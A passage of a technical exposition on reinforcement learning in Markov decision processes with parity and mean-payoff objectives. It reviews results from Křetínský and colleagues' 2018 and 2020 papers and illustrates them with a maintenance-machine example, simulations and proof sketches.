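The 2020 paper tests the forgetful strategy with 1,000 steps of exploration and 10,000 of exploitation, repeated three times. These phases are far shorter than the proof requires. In an example with two actions worth 0.5 and 0.75, the strategy identified the better action in all 50 simulated runs. The average payoff was 0.739 per step, or 98.6 percent of the best possible.

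The short phases failed in an example where the controller can stay in one state and earn 0.1 per step, or try to reach a state where it can earn 1 per step. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001. Most of the 150 runs never reached the better state during exploration, so their mean payoff stayed near 0.1, and the average over all runs was 0.262. With phase lengths computed from π_min, the average could get as close to 1 as desired. A finite-memory strategy therefore needs to know π_min, whereas a controller with infinite memory can keep extending its exploration.

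### When the controller knows only part of the graph

The 2020 paper also weakens the assumption that the controller knows the support. In its model, called a modal MDP, the controller knows that some transitions exist and others do not, but is unsure about the rest. The controller still knows π_min. The MDP may also have several end components, so exploration can now do permanent damage.

Suppose the controller does not know whether a failed repair can send the machine to the scrapyard, where it earns nothing. Křetínský, Michel and colleagues define two substitutes for the end component that it can no longer identify:

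- A *possible* end component is a set of states and actions that may turn out to be an end component, depending on which uncertain transitions exist. Work, repair, service and idle form one, since the scrapyard transition may be absent.
- A *safe* end component, defined for a given state, is one that the controller cannot leave whichever uncertain transitions exist, and from which it can always return to that state. For work, the largest one contains work, service and idle but not the action *fast*, because *fast* can lead to repair and repair might lead to the scrapyard.

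Polynomial-time algorithms find the largest components of both kinds. A controller can then run the forgetful strategy in either kind, but the guarantees differ.

In possible end components, the controller explores every action that might be harmless. With probability 1, the run's mean payoff is within ε of the best possible in the maximal end component where it finally settles. If there is no scrapyard and x is 0.8, the machine's mean payoff is nearly 0.667. If there is a scrapyard, the controller keeps testing *fast* in every cycle, so the machine ends up there with probability 1. Its mean payoff is then 0, which still meets the guarantee because 0 is the best possible in the scrapyard.

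In the safe end component, the controller avoids the action *fast* and earns nearly 0.6 whether or not the scrapyard exists. In general, again with probability 1, its mean payoff is within ε of the best any strategy can achieve without risk of leaving the starting state's maximal end component. It may therefore miss a better action that is in fact harmless.

A simulation in the 2020 paper shows both weaknesses. The best strategy would earn 0.9 per step. The controller that explored the possible component sometimes earned this much for a while, but almost every run eventually falls into a trap state with a payoff of 0.1. The cautious controller avoided the trap and averaged 0.284 over 33,000 steps, close to the 0.3 available in the safe component.

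## 2018: learning while parity holds with probability 1

A controller that learns by trying actions at random may enter a state from which it can no longer satisfy parity with probability 1. Křetínský and colleagues therefore delete all such states before the controller takes its first step. The polynomial-time deletion used for known probabilities also works here, because it requires only the support:

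1. Find the good end components.
2. Delete every state that has no path to any of them.
3. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From each remaining state, a path of fewer than |Q| steps leads to a good end component, and no remaining action can lead to a deleted state. A controller that acts at random therefore reaches a good end component within |Q| steps with probability at least (π_min/|A|)^|Q|. If it fails, it can try again from its current state, so it eventually reaches one with probability 1, whatever the exact transition probabilities are.

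The deletions can lower the best achievable mean payoff. Suppose a failed repair could send the maintenance machine to a scrapyard state that has priority 1 and that it can never leave. The algorithm deletes the scrapyard, then repair, and then the action *fast*. The controller therefore cannot use *fast* even once to estimate x, and its best mean payoff is 0.6. A controller that knew x would also have to avoid *fast*, because each use would lead to the scrapyard with positive probability.

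### Exploration also takes care of parity

The original machine needs no deletions because it is a single good end component. In such a component, the infinite-memory learner for mean payoff already satisfies parity. Each of its exploration phases lasts at least |Q| steps, so it visits a state with the smallest priority with probability at least μ = (π_min/|A|)^|Q|, whatever happened before. The probability that m phases in a row miss every such state is at most (1 − μ)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows. So with probability 1 the run visits states with the smallest priority infinitely often, and this priority is even because the component is good.

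For the machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the true probability of reaching service in four random steps is 0.32 from work and 0.26 from repair, both much higher than μ.

The mean payoff is also exactly optimal with probability 1, as it was without the parity requirement (Proposition 17 of the 2018 paper). No controller can do better, even if it knows all the probabilities and rewards.

The argument depends on the learner exploring every action. A learner that tested only *fast*, because x is the only number that affects its choice, would find the best way to work but never service the machine.

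### Learning once with finite memory

Exploring once and then exploiting forever would violate parity in the machine, because neither *slow* nor *fast* leads to service. Proposition 18 therefore adds a little random exploration that never stops:

1. Explore at random for a fixed number of steps and estimate the model.
2. Compute a strategy that maximises the mean payoff in the estimated model.
3. Follow that strategy for O steps, then act at random for |Q| steps. Repeat this step forever.

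The strategy satisfies parity with probability 1, and its mean payoff is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − γ.

If the controller has correctly chosen *fast* for the machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, each cycle consists of O steps of fast work and four random steps. The random steps reduce the reward by about 1.88 units per cycle, including the effect of the time it takes to return to work afterwards. The mean payoff is therefore about 0.667 − 1.88/(O + 4).

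| O | Mean payoff | Shortfall from 0.667 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.649 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.665 | 0.002 |

About 31 percent of the cycles include a visit to service, so with O = 100 the machine is serviced about once every 340 steps.

The parity guarantee holds even if the data are misleading. If such data make the controller choose *slow* forever, it still takes four random steps in every cycle, so it services the machine infinitely often with probability 1. The allowance γ applies only to the payoff.

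A controller that knows the graph could attempt *service* once per cycle instead of taking random steps. Each attempt loses one unit of reward on average and succeeds half the time, so the controller loses two units per successful service, compared with about six for random steps. Křetínský and colleagues use this kind of targeted visit in their introductory example, where the controller plays the better action K times and then once plays the action that can lead to the even priority. Their general construction uses random steps because the same rule then works in every good end component.

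For a general component, the controller computes O from |Q|, |A|, π_min and ε. The exploitation phase must outweigh the random steps in its own cycle and the time the strategy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Its length can stay fixed because, unlike in the infinite-memory learner, it does not have to outweigh the whole past. In a talk in May 2018, Křetínský and colleagues listed efficient implementation of these finite-memory strategies as an open problem.

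In the machine, any fixed O falls short of the optimum, for the same reason as when the probabilities are known. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives another example, in which a controller with a counter up to k earns k/(k + 2) per step. This approaches the optimum of 1 as k grows but never reaches it.

### Relearning in every cycle

Křetínský and colleagues argue that finite memory cannot improve on Proposition 18, but they rely on the lower bound that Křetínský, Michel and colleagues refuted in 2020. In a good end component, the forgetful strategy from the 2020 paper removes γ from the guarantee. Neither paper states this result, since the 2020 paper does not deal with parity, but it follows from their proofs:

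- The supplementary material to the 2020 paper observes that the forgetful strategy explores the whole end component at random again and again. Each exploration phase lasts at least |Q| steps, so it visits the smallest priority with probability at least μ, whatever happened before. As in Proposition 17, the run therefore satisfies parity with probability 1.
- The main theorem of the 2020 paper guarantees a mean payoff within ε of the best with probability 1.
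- If each of two events has probability 1, then both happen together with probability 1.

A finite-memory controller that is not given the probabilities or the rewards can therefore satisfy parity and achieve a near-optimal mean payoff, both with probability 1.

The hand-built forgetful controller for the machine never attempts *service*, so it needs one change. It now ends each cycle by attempting *service* until an attempt succeeds. If p is at least 0.2, this takes at most five attempts on average, plus one step to return to work. Six extra steps in a cycle of more than 101,000 lower the mean payoff by less than 0.0001. The total loss remains below 0.03 for every x between 0 and 1.

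The three strategies have the following guarantees in a good end component:

| Strategy | Memory | Parity | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever-longer phases | infinite | with probability 1 | the best, with probability 1 |
| Learn once | finite | with probability 1 | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| Forget and relearn | finite | with probability 1 | within ε of the best, with probability 1 |

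### When the component is only weakly good

If the smallest priority of an end component is odd, the controller cannot explore all of it forever, because visiting that priority infinitely often violates parity. The controller must eventually stay within a good end component inside the larger one.

After the initial deletions, such a good component always exists, because every remaining state has a path to one.

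The benchmark also changes to asVal, which Křetínský and colleagues define as the highest expected mean payoff that a fully informed controller can reach or approach while satisfying parity with probability 1. In a single end component, asVal equals the value of the best good end component inside it, as it does for known probabilities. For example, without the action *service*, the machine's benchmark is 0, so the controller has nothing useful to learn.

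When there are several good components, the strategy of Proposition 20 chooses one from data:

1. Explore the whole end component at random for a fixed number of steps.
2. Estimate the value of each good component and choose the one with the highest estimate.
3. Continue exploring until the run reaches the chosen component.
4. Stay there and use the learn-once strategy, with its random steps limited to actions that cannot leave the component.

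Step 3 has no time limit and needs no counter, because random exploration reaches the chosen component with probability 1. Parity may fail on runs that never reach it, but these runs have total probability zero.

With probability at least 1 − γ/2, the first two steps choose a component worth at most ε/2 less than the best. The last step loses more than another ε/2 with probability at most γ/2. The whole strategy therefore earns at least asVal − ε with probability at least 1 − γ, and it needs only finite memory.

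### Two good components separated by an odd priority

Křetínský and colleagues use a five-state example to show that the controller cannot avoid the risk of a wrong choice. The states q₁ and q₂ form one good component, q₃ and q₄ form another, and all four have priority 2. The controller can move between the pairs only through q₀, which has priority 1. A run that visits q₀ infinitely often violates parity, so with probability 1 the controller must eventually stay in one pair.

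The 2018 paper doesn't specify the probabilities and rewards, so suppose each step within the first pair leads to q₂ and earns 1 with probability u, and otherwise leads to q₁ and earns 0. The second pair works the same way, with q₄, q₃ and w in place of q₂, q₁ and u. From q₁ and q₃, the controller can also return to q₀. Staying in the first pair gives a mean payoff of u and staying in the second gives w, so the benchmark is the larger of the two. With π_min = 0.2, u and w both lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

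A simple learner takes 2,000 steps in each pair, compares the average rewards and then stays in the pair with the higher average. Starting from q₀, it visits that state at most three times, so it satisfies parity. If u and w differ by g, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong choice to exp(−2,000g²), which is about 0.7 percent for g = 0.05 and smaller for larger gaps. The learner is therefore within 0.05 of the benchmark with probability at least 99 percent.

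More samples reduce the risk but cannot remove it. The forgetful strategy does not help here, because it would have to return to q₀ in every cycle to test both pairs again.

Infinite memory does not help either. Křetínský and colleagues give only a brief argument for this, because a controller that has settled in one pair can still learn more about it. But it learns nothing more about the other pair, which is enough for a proof. Suppose some strategy satisfies parity with probability 1 and is always within ε of the benchmark with probability 1, for some ε below 0.3. Compare its behaviour in two environments:

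- In the first, u = 0.5 and w = 0.2. The strategy must eventually stay in the first pair. There is therefore some finite history after which it stays there forever with positive probability.
- In the second, u = 0.5 and w = 0.8. The same finite history is still possible, since the support is the same. As long as the controller then stays in the first pair, its observations have the same probabilities as before, because they depend only on u. So it again stays there forever with positive probability, but now it loses 0.3 per step.

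This contradicts the assumption. The proof places no limit on the strategy's memory or on how long it may explore.

Reaching the benchmark exactly is harder still. According to Proposition 15 of the 2018 paper, for every γ between 0 and 1 and every strategy, there is an environment in which the strategy reaches the exact benchmark with probability below 1 − γ. As with the 2018 claim about finite memory, a coin toss gives a counterexample when γ is 1/2 or more. A controller that picks a pair at random and stays there is exactly optimal with probability at least 1/2.

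For γ below 1/2 the statement is correct. Suppose u and w are both 0.5. Any strategy that satisfies parity then has probability at least 1/2 of settling in one particular pair. Suppose this is the first pair, and w increases very slightly. The probabilities of finite histories hardly change, and the controller cannot observe the difference while it stays in the first pair. It therefore still settles there with probability close to 1/2 or higher, although the second pair is now better. So no strategy can guarantee the exact benchmark with probability above 1/2.

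These limits apply only to the choice between good components. Once the controller has settled in one, the forgetful strategy can come within any chosen distance of that component's value with probability 1. If the larger component contains only one maximal good end component, the controller has no choice to make. It can identify that component from the support, go there and learn inside it. With probability 1, the forgetful strategy then achieves at least asVal − ε, and the infinite-memory learner achieves exactly asVal.

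## 2018: learning while parity holds on every run

Under almost-sure parity, a controller may keep attempting *service* no matter how often it has failed. If parity must hold on every run, the controller must stop after some number of failures and use a fallback strategy. Křetínský and colleagues therefore let the controller learn as before, but add a monitor that switches to the fallback if the run goes too long without the even priority it needs.

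### The fallback

Before the first step, the controller solves the parity game on the support and removes every state from which the opponent wins, along with every action that could lead to such a state. One pass is enough, because a winning strategy never enters a losing state and so uses none of the removed actions. A single memoryless strategy wins from all the remaining states, whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

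In the maintenance machine, the fallback is to play *rest* at work and then stay idle, which earns nothing. In other models, the fallback can have a decent payoff. The paper introduces the sure version with a small example in which playing one action forever satisfies parity on every run, while another action may have a higher payoff but needs luck to satisfy parity. Giving up on the second action and playing the first loses only the difference between their payoffs.

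Finding the fallback requires solving a parity game, which is harder than the polynomial-time deletion for almost-sure parity. Calude and colleagues found the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Jurdziński and Lazić (2017), in *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games*, gave another that needs only slightly more than linear space. Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, claims a polynomial-time algorithm, but two months later Doyen and Guha still did not describe any such algorithm as known. The controller solves the game only once, before it starts, so learning does not increase the time spent on this step.

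### Monitoring the learner

Suppose that, after the removals, the environment is a single good end component. The strategy behind Proposition 11 of the 2018 paper works as follows:

1. Run the infinite-memory learner, which alternates ever-longer phases of random exploration and exploitation.
2. Group the exploration phases into blocks. At the end of each block, check whether the run visited the smallest priority during one of its exploration phases.
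3. If it did, start a longer block. If it did not, switch to the fallback forever.

Every run satisfies parity. If the controller switches, the rest of the run follows a winning strategy, and the finite part before the switch does not affect parity. If it never switches, each of the infinitely many blocks contains a visit to the smallest priority, so this priority occurs infinitely often. It is even because the component is good.

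Without the monitor, the same learner reaches the best mean payoff with probability 1. The monitor changes the learner's behaviour only on runs where some block misses the smallest priority, so if such runs have total probability at most γ, the monitored learner reaches the best mean payoff with probability at least 1 − γ. On runs where the learner never gives up, the payoff is exactly optimal, not just within ε of optimal.

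### How long the blocks must be

As under almost-sure parity, each exploration phase visits the smallest priority with probability at least μ = (π_min/|A|)^|Q|. A block of n phases therefore misses it with probability at most (1 − μ)ⁿ. If block j has n_j phases, the probability that any block ever misses is at most

(1 − μ)^(n₁) + (1 − μ)^(n₂) + (1 − μ)^(n₃) + …

To keep this sum below γ, we can allow block j a miss probability of γ/2ʲ. Since (1 − μ)ⁿ is at most e^(−μn), it is enough to take

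n_j ≥ (ln(1/γ) + j ln 2)/μ.

The number of phases per block thus has to grow only linearly in j, but it cannot stay constant. With blocks of a fixed length, the bounds would sum to infinity, and in the machine a fixed limit on failed attempts leads to retirement with probability 1.

A simpler version of this strategy is enough for the maintenance machine, because the controller can attempt *service* directly and has only x to learn. It can reuse the simplified learner, which in episode j tests *fast* j times and then, for j² visits to work, plays whichever action looks better. Each episode now ends with up to j + 7 attempts at *service*, and if they all fail, the controller permanently retires the machine.

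With p = 0.5, the attempts in episode j all fail with probability 1/2^(j+7). These probabilities add up to 1/128, or about 0.0078. Half of this risk comes from the first episode, and after ten successful episodes the remaining risk is below 1 in 100,000.

If the machine is never retired, it reaches service in every episode. The outcomes of *service* are independent of those of *fast*, so they do not distort the estimate of x. The share of time spent on service attempts, like that spent on tests, tends to zero. For x = 0.8, the mean payoff is therefore exactly 0.667 with probability at least 0.992, and every run satisfies parity.

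These block lengths suit p = 0.5, but the controller does not know p. If it knows only that π_min = 0.2, it has to prepare for p = 0.2:

| Attempts in episode j | True p | All fail in episode 1 | Bound on ever retiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| j + 7 | 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| j + 7 | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.84 |
| j + 27 | 0.5 | 0.000000004 | 0.000000007 |
| j + 27 | 0.2 | 0.0019 | 0.0097 |

With j + 7 attempts and p = 0.2, the controller actually retires the machine with probability about 0.59. Allowing twenty more attempts per episode brings this below 0.01. The higher limit adds few attempts on average, since the controller stops at the first success, which takes five attempts on average.

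If π_min is wrong, every run still satisfies parity, but the payoff can be lower because the controller may retire a machine that could still have earned something.

### Two slips in the published proof

The sketch in the main text of the 2018 paper uses ζ for the success probability of one phase and gives ζⁿ as the probability that a block of n phases fails. The correct expression is (1 − ζ)ⁿ, since ζⁿ bounds the probability that all n phases succeed. The two are equal when ζ = 0.5, so the mistake would not show up in the machine with p = 0.5. With p = 0.2 and j + 7 attempts, the printed formula would give a total risk of retirement of about 0.000003 instead of 0.84.

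The full proof in the appendix uses the correct base, but it schedules each check by counting phases from the start of the run. After the first block, the checks are therefore a constant number of phases apart, about (ln 2)/μ, and a block of that length is only guaranteed to visit the smallest priority with probability at least 1/2. If that guarantee were tight, the controller would eventually give up with probability 1. Restarting the count after every check, as in the formula for n_j, repairs the proof.

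Neither slip invalidates the proposition, and the learner hardly needs long blocks. The proof assumes only that an exploration phase has |Q| steps, but the phases the learner uses to estimate probabilities are far longer. To collect N samples of every state-action pair, the learner in the 2018 analysis explores for at least N/μ episodes of |Q| steps, and the probability that all of them miss the smallest priority is at most e^(−N). For the machine with π_min = 0.2, N is in the hundreds of millions in the first phase and grows in later ones, so the monitor could check after every phase.

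### Why the payoff cannot be guaranteed with probability 1

Proposition 12 states that γ cannot be zero in general. In some good end components, every strategy that surely satisfies parity has a positive probability of missing the best mean payoff, for some choice of probabilities and rewards. The 2018 paper proves this with its own small example, but the machine is also an example. It can be proved that every strategy has to retire the machine after enough failures, even if the controller knows the probabilities.

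The claim is that for any strategy for the machine that satisfies parity on every run, even a randomised one, there is a finite history in which service has never succeeded and after which the controller stays idle forever with certainty.

Suppose there were no such history. Then we could build a bad run piece by piece:

- Whenever the machine is idle, the strategy allows some continuation in which it returns to work.
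- Whenever it is at work, pick any action that the strategy might play. If the action is *service*, let it fail. The machine then stays at work, goes to repair and comes back, or goes idle.

Repeating this gives an infinite run that visits work infinitely often but never reaches service. The smallest priority that occurs infinitely often on this run is 1, so the run violates parity. The transition graph and the strategy both allow this run, which contradicts the assumption that every run satisfies parity.

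So the history exists. It has positive probability because it is finite, and the mean payoff after it is zero. The best mean payoff is at least 0.6, so for any ε below 0.6, the controller's mean payoff also has a positive probability of falling more than ε below the best.

The γ in Proposition 11 is therefore the price of the sure guarantee, and more data cannot remove it.

The argument depends on the fallback being permanent. In the variant where the controller can call a technician while the machine is idle, it never has to switch to the fallback for good. If the learner with growing phases calls for a service in every episode, it achieves the best mean payoff with probability 1 and parity on every run. The forgetful controller from 2020 can also call for a service in every cycle, and it achieves a near-optimal payoff with finite memory. If each call succeeds with probability at least 0.2,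 then resting, calling and returning add at most seven steps on average to a cycle of over 101,000, so this controller's total loss stays below 0.03 with probability 1.

### When the component is only weakly good

If the smallest priority of the end component is odd, the controller has to settle in a good end component inside it. Lemma 13 shows that one exists whenever there is a fallback from every state. In the transition graph left by the memoryless fallback, no cycle can have an odd smallest priority, since a run could repeat that cycle forever and violate parity. Some strongly connected part of this graph has no exit, and this part, with the fallback's actions, is a good end component. In the machine, this component contains only idle.

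The benchmark is sVal, the highest expected mean payoff that a fully informed controller can reach or approach while satisfying parity on every run. It equals the value of the best good end component inside the larger end component. No surely winning strategy can do better, because almost all of its runs settle in a good end component. Proposition 14 shows that strategies can come arbitrarily close to this value with probability arbitrarily close to 1. After the initial removals, sVal therefore equals the almost-sure benchmark asVal inside a single end component.

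The strategy for Proposition 14 has three stages, each with a quarter of γ as its allowance:

| Stage | What the controller does | Permitted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Explores at random for a fixed number of steps and estimates the value of every good component | γ/4 |
| Reach | Explores until it enters the component with the highest estimate, up to a fixed limit | γ/4 |
| Monitor | Runs the monitored learner inside that component | γ/4 |

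The controller switches to the fallback forever if the learning stage misses a known transition or if the controller does not reach the chosen component in time. It cannot detect when the learning stage sees every known transition but with misleading frequencies. The allowance for the learning stage covers this case too.

All three stages succeed with probability at least (1 − γ/4)³, which is more than 1 − γ. The permitted loss ε is needed only for choosing the component. If every estimated value is within ε/2 of the true one, the chosen component has a value at most ε below the best, and the monitored learner then achieves that value exactly. The mean payoff is therefore at least sVal − ε with probability at least 1 − γ.

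The time limit on the second stage is the main difference from the almost-sure strategy, which explores for as long as it takes. With no limit, some runs would explore forever, never enter the chosen component, and possibly keep visiting an odd priority. Such runs have probability zero, but a sure guarantee must cover them. Since |Q| random steps reach the component with probability at least μ, a limit of ln(4/γ)/μ episodes is enough. For an environment of the machine's size, with π_min = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, this is about 960,000 episodes of four steps, or roughly seven years at one step per minute. The general bound for the learning stage is hundreds of millions of years.

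The fallback may leave the chosen component, since it only has to satisfy parity somewhere in the environment. A run that switches to the fallback can therefore end up with a much lower mean payoff than was possible in the chosen component.

When there is only one maximal good component, the controller can identify it from the support and skip the first stage. It then earns exactly sVal with probability at least 1 − γ. When there are several, the ε cannot be removed. The example of two good components separated by an odd priority shows this under sure parity too.

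### What the infinite memory is for

The monitored learner stores growing counts of observed transitions, and its phases and blocks get longer without limit. The forgetful strategy shows that a controller can get a near-optimal payoff without growing statistics. Without the growing blocks, however, the machine's mean payoff is zero.

Křetínský and colleagues also warn that converting parity to safety in advance can leave the payoff arbitrarily far from the best, although it would allow ordinary learning on the actions that remain. A rule such as "retire after 100 failures in a row" is a conversion of this kind.

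A controller that needs infinite memory can still be practical. After a trillion steps, a transition count fits into 40 bits, and a program can compute the phase and block lengths as it runs. However, no fixed finite machine can provide the same guarantee.

The phase lengths are a more serious obstacle. In the 2018 construction, with rewards of up to 1, exploitation phase i lasts at least about 2^(i+3) times as long as everything before it. In phase 10, the machine would run without a service for about 8,000 times as long as it had already run. Parity still holds on every run because the parity condition sets no deadline for the next service.

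The 2018 paper leaves open whether model-free algorithms, which learn without estimating the transition probabilities, can give the same guarantees. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* presents a model-free method that converges in unknown environments, but the method maximises the probability of satisfying the specification and does not enforce parity on every run while it learns.

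## 2018: environments with several end components

In an environment with several maximal end components, a run that leaves one may never return to it, so the controller may have to choose which one to stay in before it has explored the others.

Křetínský and colleagues extend their single-component strategies to such environments in two theorems. Theorem 16 covers sure parity. After the initial deletions, there is for every ε and γ one strategy that does the following, whatever the compatible probabilities and rewards are:

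- Every run satisfies parity.
- For every weakly good maximal end component S in which runs settle with positive probability,

P(MP ≥ sVal(S) − ε, given that the run settles in S) ≥ 1 − γ.

Theorem 21 covers almost-sure parity, with asVal in place of sVal, and its strategy needs only finite memory. In both theorems, the benchmark has to be read as the value of the best good end component inside S. Under sure parity, the controller may have to leave S to use its fallback, so there may be no surely winning strategy that stays within S.

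### What the condition leaves out

Suppose the owner starts in a showroom and has to buy machine A or machine B, and cannot exchange it later. Both are copies of the maintenance machine with x = 0.3, so *fast* averages 0.18 per step. *Slow* is better on both machines, earning 0.9 per step on A and 0.2 on B. The controller knows the transition graph but not these rewards.

A controller that always buys B and then learns to use it well satisfies both theorems. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it earns at least 0.15 per step with probability at least 99 percent. The theorems require nothing in A because no run settles there, so the controller meets the guarantee even though choosing B loses 0.7 per step.

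The proof of Theorem 21 allows this behaviour. Its strategy plays to satisfy parity with probability 1 until the run enters a weakly good maximal end component, then stays there and learns. Either purchase is compatible with parity, so the construction does not favour A.

An unconditional guarantee is impossible, however. If the controller buys A with probability at most 1/2, it loses at least 0.35 on average when A is the better machine. Otherwise, it loses at least that much on average when the rewards are swapped. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove a similar result for an initial choice between two absorbing states, one earning 1 per step and the other 0. Their controller knows the rewards but not which action leads to which state. Every strategy loses at least 1/2 per step on average in one of the two possible environments, because the controller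 visits the initial state only once and cannot learn from its choice.

Much of the literature on learning with average rewards avoids the problem by restricting which MDPs it considers. *REGAL* (2012), by Bartlett and Tewari, gives regret guarantees only for weakly communicating MDPs. Such an MDP has a set of states within which the controller can get from any state to any other, and under every strategy the run eventually leaves each state outside this set for good. The showroom example is not weakly communicating, because the owner of B can never get A. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* describes weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class for which a known algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal strategy from a single stream of experience.

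The other common approach is to weaken the comparison, as Theorems 16 and 21 do. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise guarantees that excuse an agent's past mistakes. They call the initial choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem and point out that, under such a guarantee, an agent in Hell counts as successful because all its remaining actions are equally good. This fairly describes the controller with machine B. The 2018 theorems are still useful, but they concern learning after the choice.

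The 2020 guarantee of Křetínský, Michel and colleagues for possible end components has the same gap, although it holds with conditional probability 1.

### Starting again in each new component

Under almost-sure parity, the controller can stay in the first weakly good component it enters, but under sure parity, its fallback may take it into another one, where it has to start learning again.

To see why, suppose a dealer can exchange the maintenance machine. Whenever the old machine is idle, the controller can offer it to the dealer. Half the time the dealer replaces it with a new machine of the same type, and otherwise the old machine comes back idle. The dealer state has priority 2. Since an exchange is final, the two machines belong to separate maximal end components. Let x = 0.8 and p = 0.5 for both, so each is worth 0.667.

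A possible fallback is to rest the old machine and keep offering it to the dealer, and to retire the new machine if it arrives. This satisfies parity on every run. If the dealer never agrees, only priority 2 occurs from some point on.

The monitored learner with up to j + 7 service attempts in episode j gives up on the old machine with probability at most 0.0078. The runs on which it gives up then reach the new machine with probability 1. If the controller continued its fallback there, it would retire the new machine at once, and every run that settled there would earn nothing. Those runs have a total probability of at most 0.0078, which would be acceptable in a guarantee about all runs together. But Theorem 16 includes a separate guarantee for the new machine, and none of the runs that settled there would meet it.

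The 2018 strategy therefore starts a fresh learner on the new machine. This learner reaches the best mean payoff with probability at least 0.992, whatever happened on the old machine. The controller gives up on both machines with probability at most 0.00006.

The general argument is short. Let e be the probability that a run ever enters S.

1. On the first entry, the fresh learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, and a successful run never leaves S. Successful runs therefore have probability at least (1 − γ)e.
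2. A run can settle in S only if it enters S, so the runs that settle there have probability at most e.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the conditional probability of at least 1 − γ.

The strategy ignores components it has already visited. If the controller restarted its learner each time the dealer returned the old machine, it could produce a run in which every service attempt fails and the dealer rejects every offer, which would violate parity.

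Because a learner starts at most once in each component, every run eventually follows either one monitored learner or the fallback forever, and both satisfy parity. Ignoring revisits also preserves the payoff guarantee, because a run that returns to S failed there on its first visit and is already counted in the allowance γ. The proof would also work with a fixed number of retries per component, since only unlimited restarts endanger parity.

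### Heading for a component with no way out

Křetínský and colleagues also describe a simpler strategy, in which the controller goes to a bottom component, a maximal end component from which no other is reachable. It can get there by any strategy and then learn as in a single end component. If it has to fall back, it can follow the fallback strategy forever without restarting, because that strategy cannot leave the component.

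With the simpler strategy, the controller gives up every component on the way to a bottom component. In the dealer example, only the new machine is a bottom component. If the old machine is worth 0.9 and the new one 0.2, the simpler strategy exchanges the better machine for the worse one, while the general strategy can keep the old machine with probability at least 1 − γ. There is no reason to expect a bottom component to have a high mean payoff. For example, if the owner could also donate the machine to a museum with priority 2 and no reward, the museum would be a bottom component worth 0.

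Under sure parity, the journey needs a time limit, after which the controller switches to its fallback. This can break the conditional guarantee of Theorem 16. Suppose the controller stops after 20 rejected offers and then leaves the old machine idle forever. About one run in a million settles on the old machine this way and earns nothing. The overall effect is negligible, but the guarantee for that component fails.

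The general strategy is more flexible because the controller can stay in a good component even if it has exits, or leave when the estimated payoff is disappointing, in the hope of doing better in a lower MEC. The theorems give no rule for choosing between the two.

### When to leave

Whether leaving is worthwhile depends on the likely payoffs elsewhere. The 2018 model assigns no probabilities to these payoffs, so suppose we add some. The controller can use three machines in a fixed order and cannot return to one it has left. Each machine is worth 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the controller learns which by using it for a while. These trials take finitely many steps, so they do not affect the mean payoff.

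We can solve this backwards. Machine 3 is worth 0.567 on average, so the controller should keep machine 2 if it is worth 0.6 or 0.9. Moving on to machine 2 is therefore worth

(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.567)/3 ≈ 0.689.

This is more than 0.6, so the controller should keep machine 1 only if it is worth 0.9.

| Rule | Expected mean payoff |
|---|---|
| Always keep machine 1 | 0.567 |
| Always go on to machine 3 | 0.567 |
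| Keep machine 1 if worth 0.9, machine 2 if worth at least 0.6 | 0.759 |
| Try all three and return to the best (if exchanges were reversible) | 0.796 |

The difference between the last two rows, about 0.037, is the loss due to irreversibility. Under the rule, the controller gives up a machine worth 0.6 when two others remain but keeps it when only one does. The rule also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the later machines are in fact all worth 0.2, a controller that gives up a first machine worth 0.6 loses 0.4 per step forever.

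Křetínský and colleagues leave open which component to choose and suggest modelling the choice as a Canadian traveller problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. A traveller wants to reach a destination by the shortest route, but some roads may be blocked. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) defines the stochastic version. The traveller knows the map, the length of each road and the probability that it is open, but learns whether a road is open only on reaching one of its ends. The task is to find a strategy that minimises the expected distance travelled, including repeated use of the same road.

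Like the traveller, the controller knows the map but has to visit a place to find out what it is worth. A traveller who meets a blocked road can turn back, but the detour makes the trip longer. A detour does not lower the controller's mean payoff if it can return, but if it cannot, the loss may be permanent. The stochastic version of the traveller's problem also needs probabilities for what the traveller has not yet seen, whereas the 2018 guarantees hold without any. Even with these probabilities, the traveller's problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so researchers have developed heuristics for it, including Monte Carlo methods.

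### Learning from more than one run, or from a mentor

If the controller can collect data from every component before it commits itself, it can learn the best choice. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give an algorithm for this case. Like the 2018 strategies, it uses the transition graph but not the probabilities. It first splits the environment into its maximal end components and the states between them, and then runs two kinds of learner at the same time:

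- Within each component, a learner estimates the best mean payoff that the controller can earn without leaving.
- Another learner treats each component as a single state with a choice between stopping and taking one of the exits. Stopping earns the component's estimated payoff, and everything else earns nothing.

The second task is an optimal stopping problem, like the one with three machines, except that the algorithm learns the exit probabilities from data. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the best expected mean payoff, and that the resulting strategy is optimal from some finite time on.

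In the earlier trade-in example, the algorithm eventually recommends trading, which is worth slightly more than keeping the old machine. The better replacement arrives 70 percent of the time, and the two options would be equally good if it arrived two thirds of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,350 trades are enough for the observed frequency to exceed two thirds with probability 95 percent. A simulator or a large fleet could supply that many trades, but an owner with one machine can trade it in only once. Yu and Heidt therefore allow data from a simulator or from several runs, and note that a single run may not reach every relevant part of the environment.

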